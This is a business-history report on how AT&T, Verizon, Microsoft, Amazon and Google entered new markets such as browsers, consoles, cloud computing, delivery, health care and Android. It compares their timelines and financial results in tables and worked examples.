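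AT&T launched the streaming service HBO Max in May 2020. By the end of 2021, HBO and HBO Max together had about 74 million subscribers, against Netflix's 222 million. By then AT&T had agreed to merge WarnerMedia, the division that included HBO, with the television company Discovery. When the merger closed in April 2022, AT&T received about $40 billion in cash and debt relief, and its shareholders received 71% of the new company.

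Verizon bought AOL in June 2015 for $4.4 billion and Yahoo's internet business two years later for about $4.5 billion. It planned to use their audiences and its data on wireless subscribers to sell targeted advertising in competition with Google and Facebook. But it wrote off $4.6 billion of the purchases in 2018, and in 2020 its media business had revenue of about $7 billion, while Google sold about $147 billion of advertising. In September 2021 Verizon sold 90% of the business to the investment firm Apollo, in a deal worth $5 billion.

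### Why computers and media failed

AT&T and Verizon had ample money for every entry, so money can't explain why only some worked. The entries differed more in what the telephone business contributed. In long distance, it supplied the customers, who could switch without changing their telephone, number or even billing company. In radio, it supplied lines that the main rival couldn't get.

AT&T contributed much less to computers. Its chairman, Robert Allen, predicted during the NCR deal that "communications and computers will be one". He forecast the technology well, but this gave AT&T no advantage because a bank could connect an NCR machine to any telephone company's network. NCR already had its own salespeople and customers, and AT&T mostly added a new layer of management.

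AT&T could have kept Time Warner's programmes for its own subscribers, but the programmes made money by being sold to every distributor. Bundling HBO Max with expensive wireless plans added viewers but gave up subscription fees. Verizon's media plan depended on subscriber data that it could not use freely. In 2016 the FCC fined Verizon for tracking wireless customers without their consent and required it to ask permission before sharing the tracking code with other companies.

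At AT&T and Verizon, the wireless business also competed with the media business for money. AT&T had about $180 billion of debt after buying Time Warner. In a government auction in early 2021, Verizon bid about $45 billion and AT&T about $23 billion for radio frequencies for their 5G networks. Both announced the sale or merger of their media businesses that May. The timing suggests that even a rich company can be quick to give up a new business when its main one needs investment.

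The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business while IBM built its lead. The delay surely hurt, but it can't fully explain AT&T's failure in computers, because AT&T later bought an established computer company, NCR, and the acquisition failed too. The regional Bell companies waited sixteen years to enter long distance and then gained customers within months. Waiting probably does less harm in a mature business with a standard product than in one where early suppliers set the standards.

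### The five entries and their dates

The long-distance row follows Verizon, the first Bell company to win approval. Where a firm bought an established company, the dates for scale and break-even mark only the change of ownership, so they are not evidence of fast growth. Verizon's media business had a low single-digit share of American digital advertising, similar to several rivals, so it counts as not having reached scale.

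| Entry | Commitment | Launch | Scale | Break-even | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, radio | Early 1922 | August 1922 | 1923, in network radio | Unknown | November 1926 |
| AT&T, computers | January 1982 | 1984 | Not reached | 1991, by buying NCR; later losses | December 1996 |
| Verizon, long distance | By September 1999 | Early 2000 | 2000 in the Northeast; 2002 nationally, with GTE | Unknown | None |
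| AT&T, film and television | October 2016 | June 2018 | 2018, by purchase | 2018, by purchase | April 2022 |
| Verizon, online media | May 2015 | June 2015 | Not reached | 2015, by buying AOL; later results unknown | September 2021 |

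## Microsoft: browsers, consoles, search, phones, cloud and workplace chat

Microsoft already supplied the operating system for most of the world's personal computers when it began six expansions between 1995 and 2017. Like AT&T and Verizon, it had ample money each time, so the results depended on how much Windows and Office could help. They helped far more with the browser and workplace chat than with phones.

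### Internet Explorer

Netscape released Navigator, the first widely popular commercial web browser, in December 1994. Microsoft had five or six developers working on a browser in early 1995 and released Internet Explorer that July. The first version was plainly worse than Navigator. Microsoft then spent more than $100 million a year on development and had over 1,000 developers working on Internet Explorer by 1999, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case over the browser.

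Microsoft estimated that Internet Explorer had about 5% of browser use in January 1996 and 36% in November 1997. Navigator fell from above 80% to 55% over the same period, and by late summer 1998 each had about half. An economist testifying for Microsoft argued that Navigator had held steady for much of 1997 and that Internet Explorer had taken share from minor browsers. The judge gave the underlying survey no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives believed that Navigator had started above 80%. By January 1997, 18 months after its launch, Internet Explorer was clearly second, with 20% of the advertisement views that one company logged.

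Internet Explorer's share of the browser market passed 90% in the early 2000s. Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012, and Microsoft began replacing it with a new browser, Edge, in 2015.

Internet Explorer never made an operating profit because Microsoft never charged for it. The court concluded that advertising and other side income would not have come close to covering the cost. Microsoft was protecting Windows, because developers could write programs that ran on Navigator whatever the operating system, and if enough did, customers would no longer need Windows in particular. Internet Explorer therefore shows how fast a dominant firm can move when its main market is at risk, and firms probably move more slowly when they enter a market only for profit.

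### How bundling wins customers

Bundling, or selling two products as one package, lowers the cost of winning customers for the second product because the seller already reaches them with the first. Netscape had to find each new user separately, for instance by mailing out discs. The court found that people used fewer than 2% of mass-mailed discs as the sender intended, so a company had to send more than 50 to gain one user. Microsoft could put its browser on a computer the customer was buying anyway, at almost no cost per person.

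The customer then had a working browser, and replacing it meant a long download over a telephone line. Netscape had charged for Navigator but could not continue once computers came with a free browser. Microsoft paid for its browser out of Windows profits, while Netscape lost much of the income it needed to improve Navigator.

Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2007) call this strategy envelopment in *Platform Envelopment*. A platform is a product through which groups of users deal with each other, as a games console connects players with game makers. Established platforms are hard to displace because they become more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. A newcomer normally needs a much better product. A firm with a platform in another market can instead add the rival's function to its own platform. The rival then loses users, and the network effect makes it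 less useful to those who remain.

Their model shows why the rival loses customers even without a discount on the package. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay between nothing and $100 for an operating system, and the same for a media player. The amounts are evenly spread, and what a person would pay for one product is unrelated to what they would pay for the other. Two separate monopolists would each charge $50 and sell to 500 people. The operating-system company then adds an equally good player and sells the two only together, for $100. The rival, still charging $50, keeps only the 250 people who value the player above $50 and the operating system below $50, half its former customers. The operating-system company loses 125 of its old customers, who don't value the player enough to buy the package, but it sells 375 packages and collects $37,500 instead of $25,000.

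Eisenmann and colleagues expect bundling a complement (a product used together with the first) to work best when the two products' users overlap heavily. If the people who most want the operating system also most want the player, the rival has no customers left.

Economists of the Chicago school doubted that a monopolist could gain by bundling. If a customer will pay $100 for an operating system and a browser together, and browsers cost $10 elsewhere, the monopolist can charge $90 for the operating system alone. Eisenmann and colleagues reply, citing a result by the economist Michael Whinston, that this argument holds only if the second market is perfectly competitive, its product is useless without the monopolist's, and larger suppliers have no cost advantage. None of these conditions applied to Navigator, which dominated its market, also ran on Apple computers, and spread its development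 costs over millions of users.

Bundling with Windows was only part of the reason Internet Explorer gained share. Its share climbed quickly only after version 3.0, in late 1996, came close to Navigator in quality. Microsoft also paid AOL a bounty for each subscriber it converted, limited what computer makers could do to promote Navigator, and threatened to cancel the Apple version of Office. The US District Court for the District of Columbia judged that including the browser in Windows had probably helped, but that Internet Explorer would not have overtaken Navigator in three years without these other measures. There is no comparison group to separate the effects.

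### Teams

Slack, launched in 2014, was the leading workplace chat service when Microsoft announced Teams in November 2016. Microsoft released Teams in March 2017 and included it in most business subscriptions to Office. Slack's cheapest paid plan cost about $80 a year per employee, so a company of 1,000 people with one of those subscriptions could pay $80,000 a year for Slack or use Teams at no extra cost. Most offices that wanted chat already had Office, so the potential users of Teams were nearly all Office users.

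In a survey of IT staff by the software company Spiceworks in late 2018, 21% of firms used Teams and 15% used Slack. Teams had 13 million daily users by July 2019, slightly more than Slack. The pandemic then raised its daily users from 20 million in November 2019 to 75 million in April 2020, far faster than bundling alone would have.

However, Microsoft already had workplace messaging products before Teams. Its *Note 21* (2013) lists two, Lync and Yammer. Lync, renamed Skype for Business, was still the most common chat product in the Spiceworks survey, at 44%. Microsoft moved many of those customers to Teams, so the year or two that Teams took to reach scale understates how long Microsoft had been in the market. Microsoft does not publish Teams' profit. The European Commission later pressed Microsoft to sell Office without Teams.

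### Search

Microsoft opened MSN Search in 1998 with results from other companies. It began building its own search engine in 2003 and launched it in early 2005. Microsoft (2005) told shareholders that year that owning the technology could bring a long-term advantage. Internet Explorer, used by roughly nine in ten people online, sent searches to MSN by default. Even so, Microsoft's share of American searches fell from about 15% in mid-2005 to 8% in May 2009, according to the research firm comScore.

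Microsoft relaunched the service as Bing in June 2009. Its share reached 17.9% by mid-2013, according to Microsoft's *Online Services Division Performance* (2013). Over those four years, Google's share stayed at about two-thirds, while Yahoo's fell from about 20% to 11%. Bing had mostly taken users from Yahoo, whose results it was already supplying under a partnership.

Being the default helped Microsoft's search engine less than its browser because users could switch search engines in seconds. Replacing Internet Explorer in 1997 required downloading a large file, while switching to Google in 2005 only required typing its address. Bundling discourages switching only to the extent that switching is inconvenient, and Google's results were generally better. The default still had some effect, as a federal court found in 2024 that about 80% of searches in Edge went to Bing, though people who strongly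 prefer Google had probably left Edge already.

The online division, which also ran the MSN website and sold advertising, lost about $18.8 billion between fiscal 2007 and 2013 (Microsoft's fiscal years end in June). About $6.2 billion of this came from writing down past acquisitions in 2012, mainly the advertising company aQuantive. Microsoft (2012) said the division was improving but that it now expected less growth and profit. Bing made its first profit in 2015, ten years after Microsoft launched its own search engine.

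### Phones

Microsoft had sold software for phones and handheld computers since the early 2000s. Its mobile division lost about $0.8 billion from fiscal 2002 to 2005, but by 2007 Windows Mobile ran on about 12% of smartphones sold worldwide, second only to Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones. In a 2010 revision of their paper, Eisenmann and colleagues listed Windows Mobile as a successful entry. Apple's iPhone and Google's Android had overtaken it by then, and Microsoft launched an incompatible replacement, Windows Phone, that October.

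The researchers classed 34 of the 42 envelopment attempts on the same list as successes. This is a poor base rate because the cases came from teaching materials and business articles, which over-represent well-known ventures. The researchers wanted examples for their theory and did not claim the sample was representative. Some of the successes, including Google Reader and Microsoft's web-video software Silverlight, also didn't last.

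Nokia adopted Windows Phone in 2011, and Microsoft agreed in September 2013 to buy Nokia's phone business for about $7.2 billion. Windows Phone passed BlackBerry that year to rank third among smartphone systems, with about 3% of world sales, though it briefly reached 10% in the largest European markets. The purchase closed in April 2014. In July 2015 Microsoft announced a write-down of about $7.6 billion. Microsoft (2015) booked the final charge at $7.5 billion, plus $780 million for restructuring. eWeek's *$7.5 Billion Nokia Write-Down Slashes Microsoft's Q4 Earnings* (2015) reports that the company also cut 7,800 jobs, mostly in phones. By late 2017 Microsoft had stopped developing new phones and features.

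Microsoft's dominance in PCs helped it very little in phones. Nearly everyone who bought a smartphone in a rich country also used Windows, but Microsoft could not include a phone with Windows. Customers had to spend hundreds of dollars on a separate device and give up the apps available on an iPhone or Android phone. App makers often skipped Windows Phone because it had few users, and the lack of apps kept users away. Phone makers could also use Android without a licence fee, while Microsoft charged for its system until 2014. Microsoft's best remaining advantage was Office, which it gave up by releasing Office for the iPhone in 2013.

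Microsoft's failure in phones cannot by itself show that dominance in one market never helps a firm enter another that has its own platforms. Microsoft was also late and abandoned its existing phone software, and either could have hurt a firm with no Windows business. Microsoft did much better in consoles, which also have their own platforms.

### Consoles

Microsoft approved the Xbox in early 2000 and launched it in November 2001. Sega had just stopped making consoles, so the Xbox had only two large rivals, Sony and Nintendo, and was almost certain to rank in the top three. It sold about 24 million units, slightly more than Nintendo's GameCube, while Sony's PlayStation 2 sold more than 150 million. Its successor, the Xbox 360 (2005), sold about 84 million, nearly as many as the PlayStation 3.

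Windows contributed little to the Xbox beyond money and developers' familiarity with Microsoft's tools. Platform Papers' *Platform Envelopment and Network Effects* notes that a new platform without outside software can make its own, try to offer much better technology, or absorb the functions of another device. Microsoft took the first route by buying Bungie, the studio behind the game *Halo*. Players replace their consoles every several years, so a newcomer gets a new chance with each generation. Phone owners replace their handsets more often but want to keep their old apps.

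Microsoft sold the first consoles below cost and hoped to recover the money on games. Microsoft's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2004* (2004) and later accounts give these operating results, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Xbox division | Online division |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2003 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 2004 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2005 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2006 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
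| 2007 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| 2008 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| 2009 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| 2010 | 0.5 | −2.4 |
| 2011 | 1.3 | −2.6 |
| 2012 | 0.4 | −8.1 |
| 2013 | 0.9 | −1.3 |

The Xbox division lost about $7 billion before its first annual profit, in fiscal 2008. That was more than six years after launch and eight years after the decision to enter, in line with Biggadike's estimate for corporate ventures. The 2007 loss includes $1.1 billion to extend the warranty on the Xbox 360. Profits over the six years to 2013 recovered only about half of the earlier losses.

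These figures are only a rough guide to the Xbox's results, because the division also sold PC games and mice and, in later years, phone software. They also depend on the accounting method. The division's losses for fiscal 2003 to 2005 total $2.8 billion in the main discussion of results but $2.2 billion in the same report's segment notes, which leave out most of the cost of paying staff in shares.

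### Azure

Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006. Microsoft announced its competing service, Azure, in October 2008 and began charging for it in February 2010, about four years after Amazon's launch. That delay was longer than the three years between the iPhone and Windows Phone, so a late start alone can't explain Windows Phone's failure.

At first Azure mostly ran programs written specially for it, which gave existing customers little reason to move. In 2013 Microsoft fully opened it to ordinary business software, including programs running on the rival operating system Linux. By 2014 Azure was second to Amazon, with about 10% of the market by the research firm Synergy's estimates. Its share was close to 20% by about 2020, while Amazon kept roughly a third throughout.

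Azure had an advantage that Windows Phone lacked. Thousands of companies already ran Microsoft's server software, had contracts with Microsoft and employed staff trained on its products. They could move one system to Azure and keep the rest in their own server rooms, and many also used Amazon, whereas a phone buyer usually had to choose one platform. Most business computing had not yet moved to the cloud in 2010, so Amazon's lead covered only a small part of the eventual market.

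Microsoft could also invest for years without showing a loss. Microsoft's *Segment Information & Geo Data* places Azure in the same division as server software, and that division's operating profit rose from $5.4 billion in fiscal 2010 to $7.5 billion in 2012. Outsiders therefore can't tell when Azure first made money or how much it lost before that. Microsoft's commercial cloud business passed $8 billion in annualized revenue in mid-2015, but that figure included online subscriptions to Office.

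### The six entries and their dates

The dates for search start from Microsoft's own engine, and the break-even figure for Xbox is for its whole division. Windows Phone counts as reaching scale because it ranked third, although its 3% share gave it little influence.

| Entry | Commitment | Launch | Scale | Break-even | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Early 1995 | July 1995 | 1996 | Never, as a free product | None; Edge replaced it |
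| Xbox | Early 2000 | November 2001 | 2002 | Fiscal 2008 | None |
| Web search (Bing) | 2003 | Early 2005 | 2005 | 2015 | None |
| Windows Phone | Late 2008 | October 2010 | 2013, with 3% | Not reached | 2017 |
| Azure | By October 2008 | February 2010 | 2014 | Unknown | None |
| Teams | 2016 | March 2017 | 2018 | Unknown | None |

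## Amazon: cloud computing, delivery, advertising, phones and health care

Amazon led American online retailing when it began each of five expansions between 2003 and 2018. Its lead was narrowest at the start, since merchants on eBay together sold several times as much as Amazon in 2005. Cloud computing and parcel delivery grew out of services Amazon's shop already needed, and advertising sold access to the shop's customers. The Fire Phone and health care had weaker links to the shop, and Amazon did not become a leading supplier of either.

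### Building for itself, then selling

Amazon often builds a service for its own use, where its large volume lowers the cost per unit, and then sells the service to other companies. In an invented example, a retailer's data centres cost $100 million a year regardless of use, plus 2 cents per server-hour. If its website uses a billion server-hours a year, each one costs 12 cents. A small company that uses 10 million server-hours a year, and spends $2 million on its own server room plus the same 2 cents per server-hour, pays 22 cents for each.

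The retailer can charge the small company 15 cents and still make a profit. If outside customers buy another billion hours and the data centres have room for them, the cost falls to 7 cents and the retailer can cut its price again. A newcomer without a shop would have to cover the fixed cost before it had any volume.

Selling other companies a service that Amazon built for itself works only if the cost per unit falls substantially as volume grows and those companies want roughly the same service. Cloud computing met both conditions, delivery mostly did, and health care met neither.

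### Cloud computing

In the early 2000s Amazon's software teams built separate storage and database systems for each project. In 2003 its executives decided to build shared systems that other companies could also rent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out storage in March 2006 and servers that August.

Amazon's executives have denied the popular story that AWS began by renting out servers left idle after the Christmas rush. Amazon would also have needed those servers back every November, while customers were still using them. It didn't finish moving its own web servers onto AWS until November 2010. The retail business supplied AWS with engineers who knew how to run huge systems cheaply, but it was not AWS's first big customer, so AWS fits the pattern less neatly than people often assume.

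For nine years, outsiders had to guess the size of AWS because Amazon counted its revenue in a line called "North America, Other", together with advertising and credit cards (AWSInsider, 2015). That line came to $5.39 billion in 2014, and AWS made up 86% of it. When Amazon first reported AWS separately, in April 2015, AWS accounted for about 7% of the company's revenue (Reuters, 2015).

Amazon's filings give these yearly figures, in billions of dollars:

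| Year | AWS sales | AWS operating profit | Advertising sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4.6 | 0.7 | – |
| 2015 | 7.9 | 1.9 | – |
| 2016 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2017 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 2018 | 25.7 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 35.0 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 2020 | 45.4 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| 2021 | 62.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| 2022 | 80.1 | 22.8 | 37.7 |
| 2023 | 90.8 | 24.6 | 46.9 |
| 2024 | 107.6 | 39.8 | 56.2 |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 45.6 | 68.6 |

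Amazon (2016) overstates the profits for 2014 and 2015 because it leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which later filings include. AWS was already profitable in 2013, the earliest year for which Amazon published separate results, so it broke even within seven years of launch and possibly much sooner.

AWS has cut its prices more than a hundred times since 2006, yet its operating profit rose from 25% of sales in 2016 to 35% in 2025. Part of that increase probably came from customers moving to more profitable services, and the rest from costs per unit falling faster than prices. By 2017 AWS could pay for Amazon's other expansions. It earned more that year than Amazon as a whole, because the rest of the company lost money.

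AWS ranked among the top three suppliers in 2007, its first full year, because almost no other company rented out servers by the hour. Under the usual definition, 2007 is a fair date for when AWS reached scale, but it is weak evidence of how soon AWS mattered to established computer companies.

In Amazon (2018), founder Jeff Bezos credited AWS's success partly to a seven-year head start over "like-minded competition". The seven years fit better if they end in 2013, when Azure fully opened to ordinary business software, than in 2010, when Azure launched. Either way, Amazon had years to lower its costs before a rival of similar size offered a comparable service.

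AWS is now growing faster than it has for years, mainly because of demand for AI. It sold $46.0 billion of services in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier and equivalent to $184 billion a year, and made an operating profit of $17.8 billion (Amazon, 2026). The growth is expensive. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. In the year to September, Amazon's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion.

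### Parcel delivery

Amazon used to hand nearly all its American parcels to UPS, FedEx and the Postal Service. At Christmas 2013, online orders overwhelmed UPS, many presents arrived late, and Amazon refunded customers' shipping charges. By spring 2014, Amazon was testing its own deliveries in several cities. It later leased cargo planes, and in 2018 it began helping people start small delivery firms that work for Amazon.

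A van and its driver cost about the same each day however many stops they make. If they cost $360 a day, delivering 60 parcels costs $6 per parcel, and delivering 180 costs $2. UPS and FedEx had spent decades building up enough parcels to fill their rounds. Amazon already had the parcels, and it could deliver those going to crowded suburbs itself and leave remote addresses to the Postal Service.

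Pitney Bowes, which makes mailing equipment and tracks the industry, estimated that Amazon delivered 1.9 billion parcels in the United States in 2019 and 4.2 billion in 2020. The 2020 total put Amazon third, behind the Postal Service and UPS and ahead of FedEx, six years after its first delivery tests. For 2024, Pitney Bowes estimated 6.3 billion parcels for Amazon and 4.7 billion for UPS. These totals include Amazon's own orders, so they don't measure how much delivery it sells.

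Amazon does not publish the cost of delivering a parcel, but its quarterly results allow a rough check. Amazon reported how fast its worldwide shipping costs and the number of items sold grew in 2022, each compared with the same quarter a year earlier:

| Quarter of 2022 | Shipping costs | Items sold | Implied cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +14% | 0% | +14% |
| Second | +9% | +1% | +8% |
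| Third | +10% | +11% | −1% |
| Fourth | +4% | +8% | −4% |

Fuel prices and wages were rising early that year, and many of Amazon's buildings and vans were underused because it had doubled the size of its network during the pandemic. Costs per item began to fall as orders caught up with capacity. A strong dollar also lowered the reported cost of foreign deliveries, so the improvement was probably smaller than it looks. Faster delivery raises costs too, so it is hard to tell whether higher costs reflect better service or inefficiency.

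Amazon has expanded more slowly into selling delivery to other companies. Most of its outside customers are merchants on its marketplace, who sold 59% of all items on Amazon in late 2022. Many of them pay Amazon to store, pack and deliver their goods, partly because this makes it easier to qualify for its Prime delivery programme. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is challenging this link in court.

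Amazon sells much less delivery to businesses outside its marketplace than to merchants on it. It began collecting parcels from outside businesses in 2018, stopped in 2020 when its own orders took up its delivery capacity, and later started again. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026) groups shipping services with health care, credit cards and some video licensing, and together they brought in only $5.9 billion in 2025, compared with nearly $90 billion in revenue at UPS. Amazon also collected $172 billion in fees from marketplace merchants that year, but this figure combines delivery with sales commissions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it earns from delivery or whether delivery makes a profit.

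Amazon's delivery network nevertheless reduced its dependence on outside carriers. In January 2025 UPS announced that it would cut the volume it carried for Amazon by more than half by the second half of 2026. Amazon planned to triple its rural delivery network by the end of 2026, which would extend it to the addresses where delivery routes are hardest to fill.

### Advertising

When Amazon started selling advertising, it already had millions of people searching for things to buy and merchants who wanted to appear at the top of the results. In 2008 it launched Product Ads, which charged outside retailers for each click through to their own websites. In 2012 it began selling Sponsored Products, which let merchants pay for a better position on Amazon itself.

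The research firm eMarketer estimated that Amazon became the third-largest seller of digital advertising in the United States in 2018, with about 4% of the market, far behind Google and Facebook. This was ten years after Amazon launched Product Ads and six years after it launched Sponsored Products, the format that brought most of the growth. The 2008 launch of Product Ads is the better starting date, because Amazon was already using it to sell advertising to outside companies.

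The advertising figures up to 2018 come from an "Other" line in Amazon's *2018 Annual Report* that consists mainly of advertising. That line more than doubled in 2018, partly because new accounting rules led Amazon to count as sales some advertising payments that it had previously subtracted from its costs.

Advertising was probably one of Amazon's cheapest expansions to run, because merchants who buy ads usually have Amazon accounts already and space on the results page costs almost nothing. Amazon does not publish its advertising profit, but in 2025 its businesses outside AWS made a profit of $34.4 billion on $588 billion of sales. If Amazon kept half of its $68.6 billion in advertising revenue as profit, advertising accounted for nearly all of that $34.4 billion.

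Amazon's advertising sales rose 11% from a year earlier to $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Underlying growth was probably faster, because Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale in most large countries from the third quarter to the second.

### The Fire Phone

Amazon started work on a phone in 2010, launched it in July 2014 and stopped selling it in 2015. The Fire Phone cost $199 with a two-year contract, the same as a new iPhone, and was available only on AT&T's network in the United States. It ran a modified version of Android without Google's apps, and its app store had far fewer apps than those on other phones.

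One of the Fire Phone's main features identified objects through the camera and offered to sell them on Amazon. This was more useful to Amazon than to someone choosing a phone. Amazon had done well with a cheap tablet, the Kindle Fire, but the phone had no such price advantage. Six weeks after the launch, Amazon cut the phone's price to 99 cents with a contract. That October it announced a charge of $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers.

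Amazon's retail business had no use for phones in its own operations, so it could not lower their cost through internal demand. It also could not add a phone to an order that customers were already placing, as it added advertisements to search results. Microsoft had the same problems with Windows Phone.

Amazon lost much less on phones than Microsoft did, because it hadn't bought a phone maker and it gave up after about a year. Bezos later told shareholders that developers and lessons from the phone had sped up work on the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant that became a leader in its market. He may well be right, but this report still counts the Fire Phone as a failure, because a firm can almost always name some benefit from a failed product. In 2026 Amazon still makes tablets, speakers and e-readers, but it sells no phone.

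### Health care

In January 2018 Amazon, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and the bank JPMorgan Chase announced a joint venture, later named Haven, to lower the cost of medical care for their employees. It closed in early 2021 without selling anything. In 2019 Amazon opened Amazon Care, which offered its staff in the Seattle area video consultations and nurse visits at home. Amazon began selling the service to other employers in 2021 and closed it at the end of 2022, after telling staff that it was not complete enough for large employers.

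Haven and Amazon Care started from Amazon's own demand, as AWS and delivery had, but that demand did little to lower costs. The three companies behind Haven had about 1.2 million employees spread across the country, while insurers negotiate hospital prices separately in each local market. If 10,000 of those employees lived in a metropolitan area of 2 million people, they would have made up half a percent of a hospital's potential patients, too few for Haven to negotiate a lower price.

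Amazon had more lasting results with companies it bought. In September 2018 it paid about $750 million for PillPack, an online pharmacy that sorts pills into packets for each dose, and in 2020 it opened Amazon Pharmacy. In February 2023 it completed its $3.9 billion purchase of One Medical, a chain of primary-care clinics. Several obstacles made these businesses expand more slowly than cloud computing.

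Unlike cloud computing, health care is licensed state by state, and a doctor usually needs a licence from the state where the patient is. Many states also bar ordinary companies from employing doctors to practise medicine, so One Medical manages clinics for practices that doctors own. Online pharmacies need permission from nearly every state they post medicines to, which made PillPack's existing licences valuable.

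Insurers pay most of the bills, so patients respond less to lower prices than shoppers do. Pharmacies also depend on pharmacy benefit managers, which run insurers' drug plans and some of which own competing mail-order pharmacies. In 2016, before Amazon bought PillPack, the benefit manager Express Scripts threatened to drop PillPack from its network, and PillPack would have lost about a third of its customers. Express Scripts backed down after PillPack campaigned publicly. Dropping PillPack would have been a case of foreclosure against a new entrant.

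Clinics need local staff. A doctor can see perhaps 20 patients a day, and the thousandth doctor a company hires sees no more than the first. One Medical's filings, in millions of dollars, show what growth did to its losses before Amazon took over:

| Year | Revenue | Net loss | Loss as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | 89 | 23% |
| 2021 | 623 | 255 | 41% |
| 2022 | 1,045 | 398 | 38% |

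Revenue nearly tripled in two years, and losses more than quadrupled. Part of the increase came from One Medical's 2021 purchase of Iora Health, a loss-making clinic chain for older patients, so the figures don't prove that larger chains are less efficient. But they show no sign of the falling unit costs that made AWS profitable.

Health care also shares little with retail beyond customers' names and addresses. People who trust Amazon with deliveries don't necessarily want it to choose their doctor. Pharmacy overlaps most with retail, because Amazon can deliver medicines in vans already going to the same street.

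One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy are still open in 2026, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, listed the pharmacy among newer businesses making encouraging progress. The $5.9 billion line that includes shipping also covers health care services, though probably not medicines sold online. Even if the whole line were health care, it would be about 0.1% of American health spending, which exceeds $5 trillion a year.

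Haven, Amazon Care, PillPack and One Medical count as one entry because all four were attempts to enter health care. Counting pharmacies and clinics separately would add a second entry that has not reached scale and lower Amazon's success rate from three in five to three in six.

### Amazon's own chips

In 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, reportedly for about $350 million. This was upstream integration, since AWS had been buying its processors from Intel and others. Annapurna first designed chips that took over background work, such as networking and security, from the servers' main processors, which left more of each server to rent out. In November 2018 AWS introduced Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and two years later it announced Trainium, a chip for training AI models.

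Amazon said in December 2025 that Graviton had supplied more than half of the new processor capacity at AWS for three years in a row. Graviton's share of all installed processors must be lower, because older servers stay in use for years, but Amazon doesn't publish that figure. The claim excludes AI chips, many of which AWS buys from Nvidia. By this measure, Amazon took about eight years from the purchase to supply most of its new general-purpose processors.

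Amazon was a guaranteed customer for its own chips, so it did not have to persuade a computer maker to try an unknown one. It could also pass part of the saving on to customers. Amazon estimated that customers who used its Graviton and Trainium chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on its October 2026 earnings call. The estimate depends on what those customers would otherwise have rented.

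The count of twenty-six excludes the chips because they serve Amazon's own demand. AWS customers rent computing time on them but don't buy them. This may soon change, since Jassy said on the same call that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. If it does, selling chips to outside customers will count as a new entry, about twelve years after Amazon bought Annapurna.

### The five entries and their dates

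The scale date for delivery is based on the parcels Amazon carried in the United States, including its own orders. The health care dates start from the announcement of Haven, and the purchase of PillPack, which already had customers, counts as the launch.

| Entry | Commitment | Launch | Scale | Break-even | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 2003 | March 2006 | 2007, in a new market | By 2013 | None |
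| Parcel delivery | About 2013 | 2014 | 2020 | Unknown | None |
| Advertising | By 2008 | 2008 | 2018, with 4% | Unknown | None |
| Fire Phone | 2010 | July 2014 | Not reached | Not reached | 2015 |
| Health care | January 2018 | September 2018, by purchase | Not reached | Unknown | None; Haven and Amazon Care closed |

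## Google: phones, browsers, cloud, broadband and driverless cars

Google began six expansions between 2005 and 2010 and paid for them with revenue from the ads it sells next to search results. Search still brings in about half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. In the third quarter of 2026, search accounted for $63.35 billion of the $127.58 billion total, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In mid-2005, Google had about 37% of American searches and Yahoo had 30%, by comScore's count. Google's share had risen to more than 60% by 2008.

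The seventh entry is a car that Apple worked on for ten years and never sold, a useful contrast with Waymo, Google's driverless-car business.

### Why Google gave products away

People reach a search engine through a browser or a phone, and whoever makes the browser or phone chooses the default search engine. Google's income therefore depended partly on companies that could charge for the default or give it to a rival. In 2006 Google complained to antitrust officials that a new version of Internet Explorer steered searches to Microsoft. Owning a browser and a phone operating system would remove much of that risk, even if neither made money from its users.

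Suppose 500 million people each bring in $10 a year from search advertising on their phones. If another company makes the phones' software and takes 36% for making Google the default search engine, Google keeps $6.40 per person. If Google makes the software and gives phone makers and networks 15%, it keeps $8.50. The extra $2.10 per person comes to $1.05 billion a year. If the software costs $500 million a year to develop, Google is $550 million a year better off, although the phone-software business alone would show no sales and a $500 million annual loss. Most of these numbers are invented, but a witness in the American antitrust case over search disclosed that Google paid Apple 36% of search revenue for the default in Apple's browser.

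Google would gain far more if the other company would otherwise have refused to offer Google Search at any price, because Android would then protect the full $10.

### Android and Chrome

Google bought Android, a small start-up, in July 2005, reportedly for about $50 million. It reworked the design after Apple unveiled the iPhone in January 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Phone makers paid no licence fee, but they had to install Google's search engine to get its app store.

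Android's share of smartphones sold worldwide rose from about 4% in 2009 to 23% in 2010, by Gartner's estimates. That put it second to Nokia's Symbian, two years after launch and five years after Google bought it. Samsung, HTC and Motorola made the phones, so Google could add tens of millions of users without making phones itself. Verizon, which could not yet sell the iPhone, reportedly spent $100 million promoting one Android model. Smartphone sales also roughly doubled between 2008 and 2010, so Android could grow quickly by winning first-time buyers.

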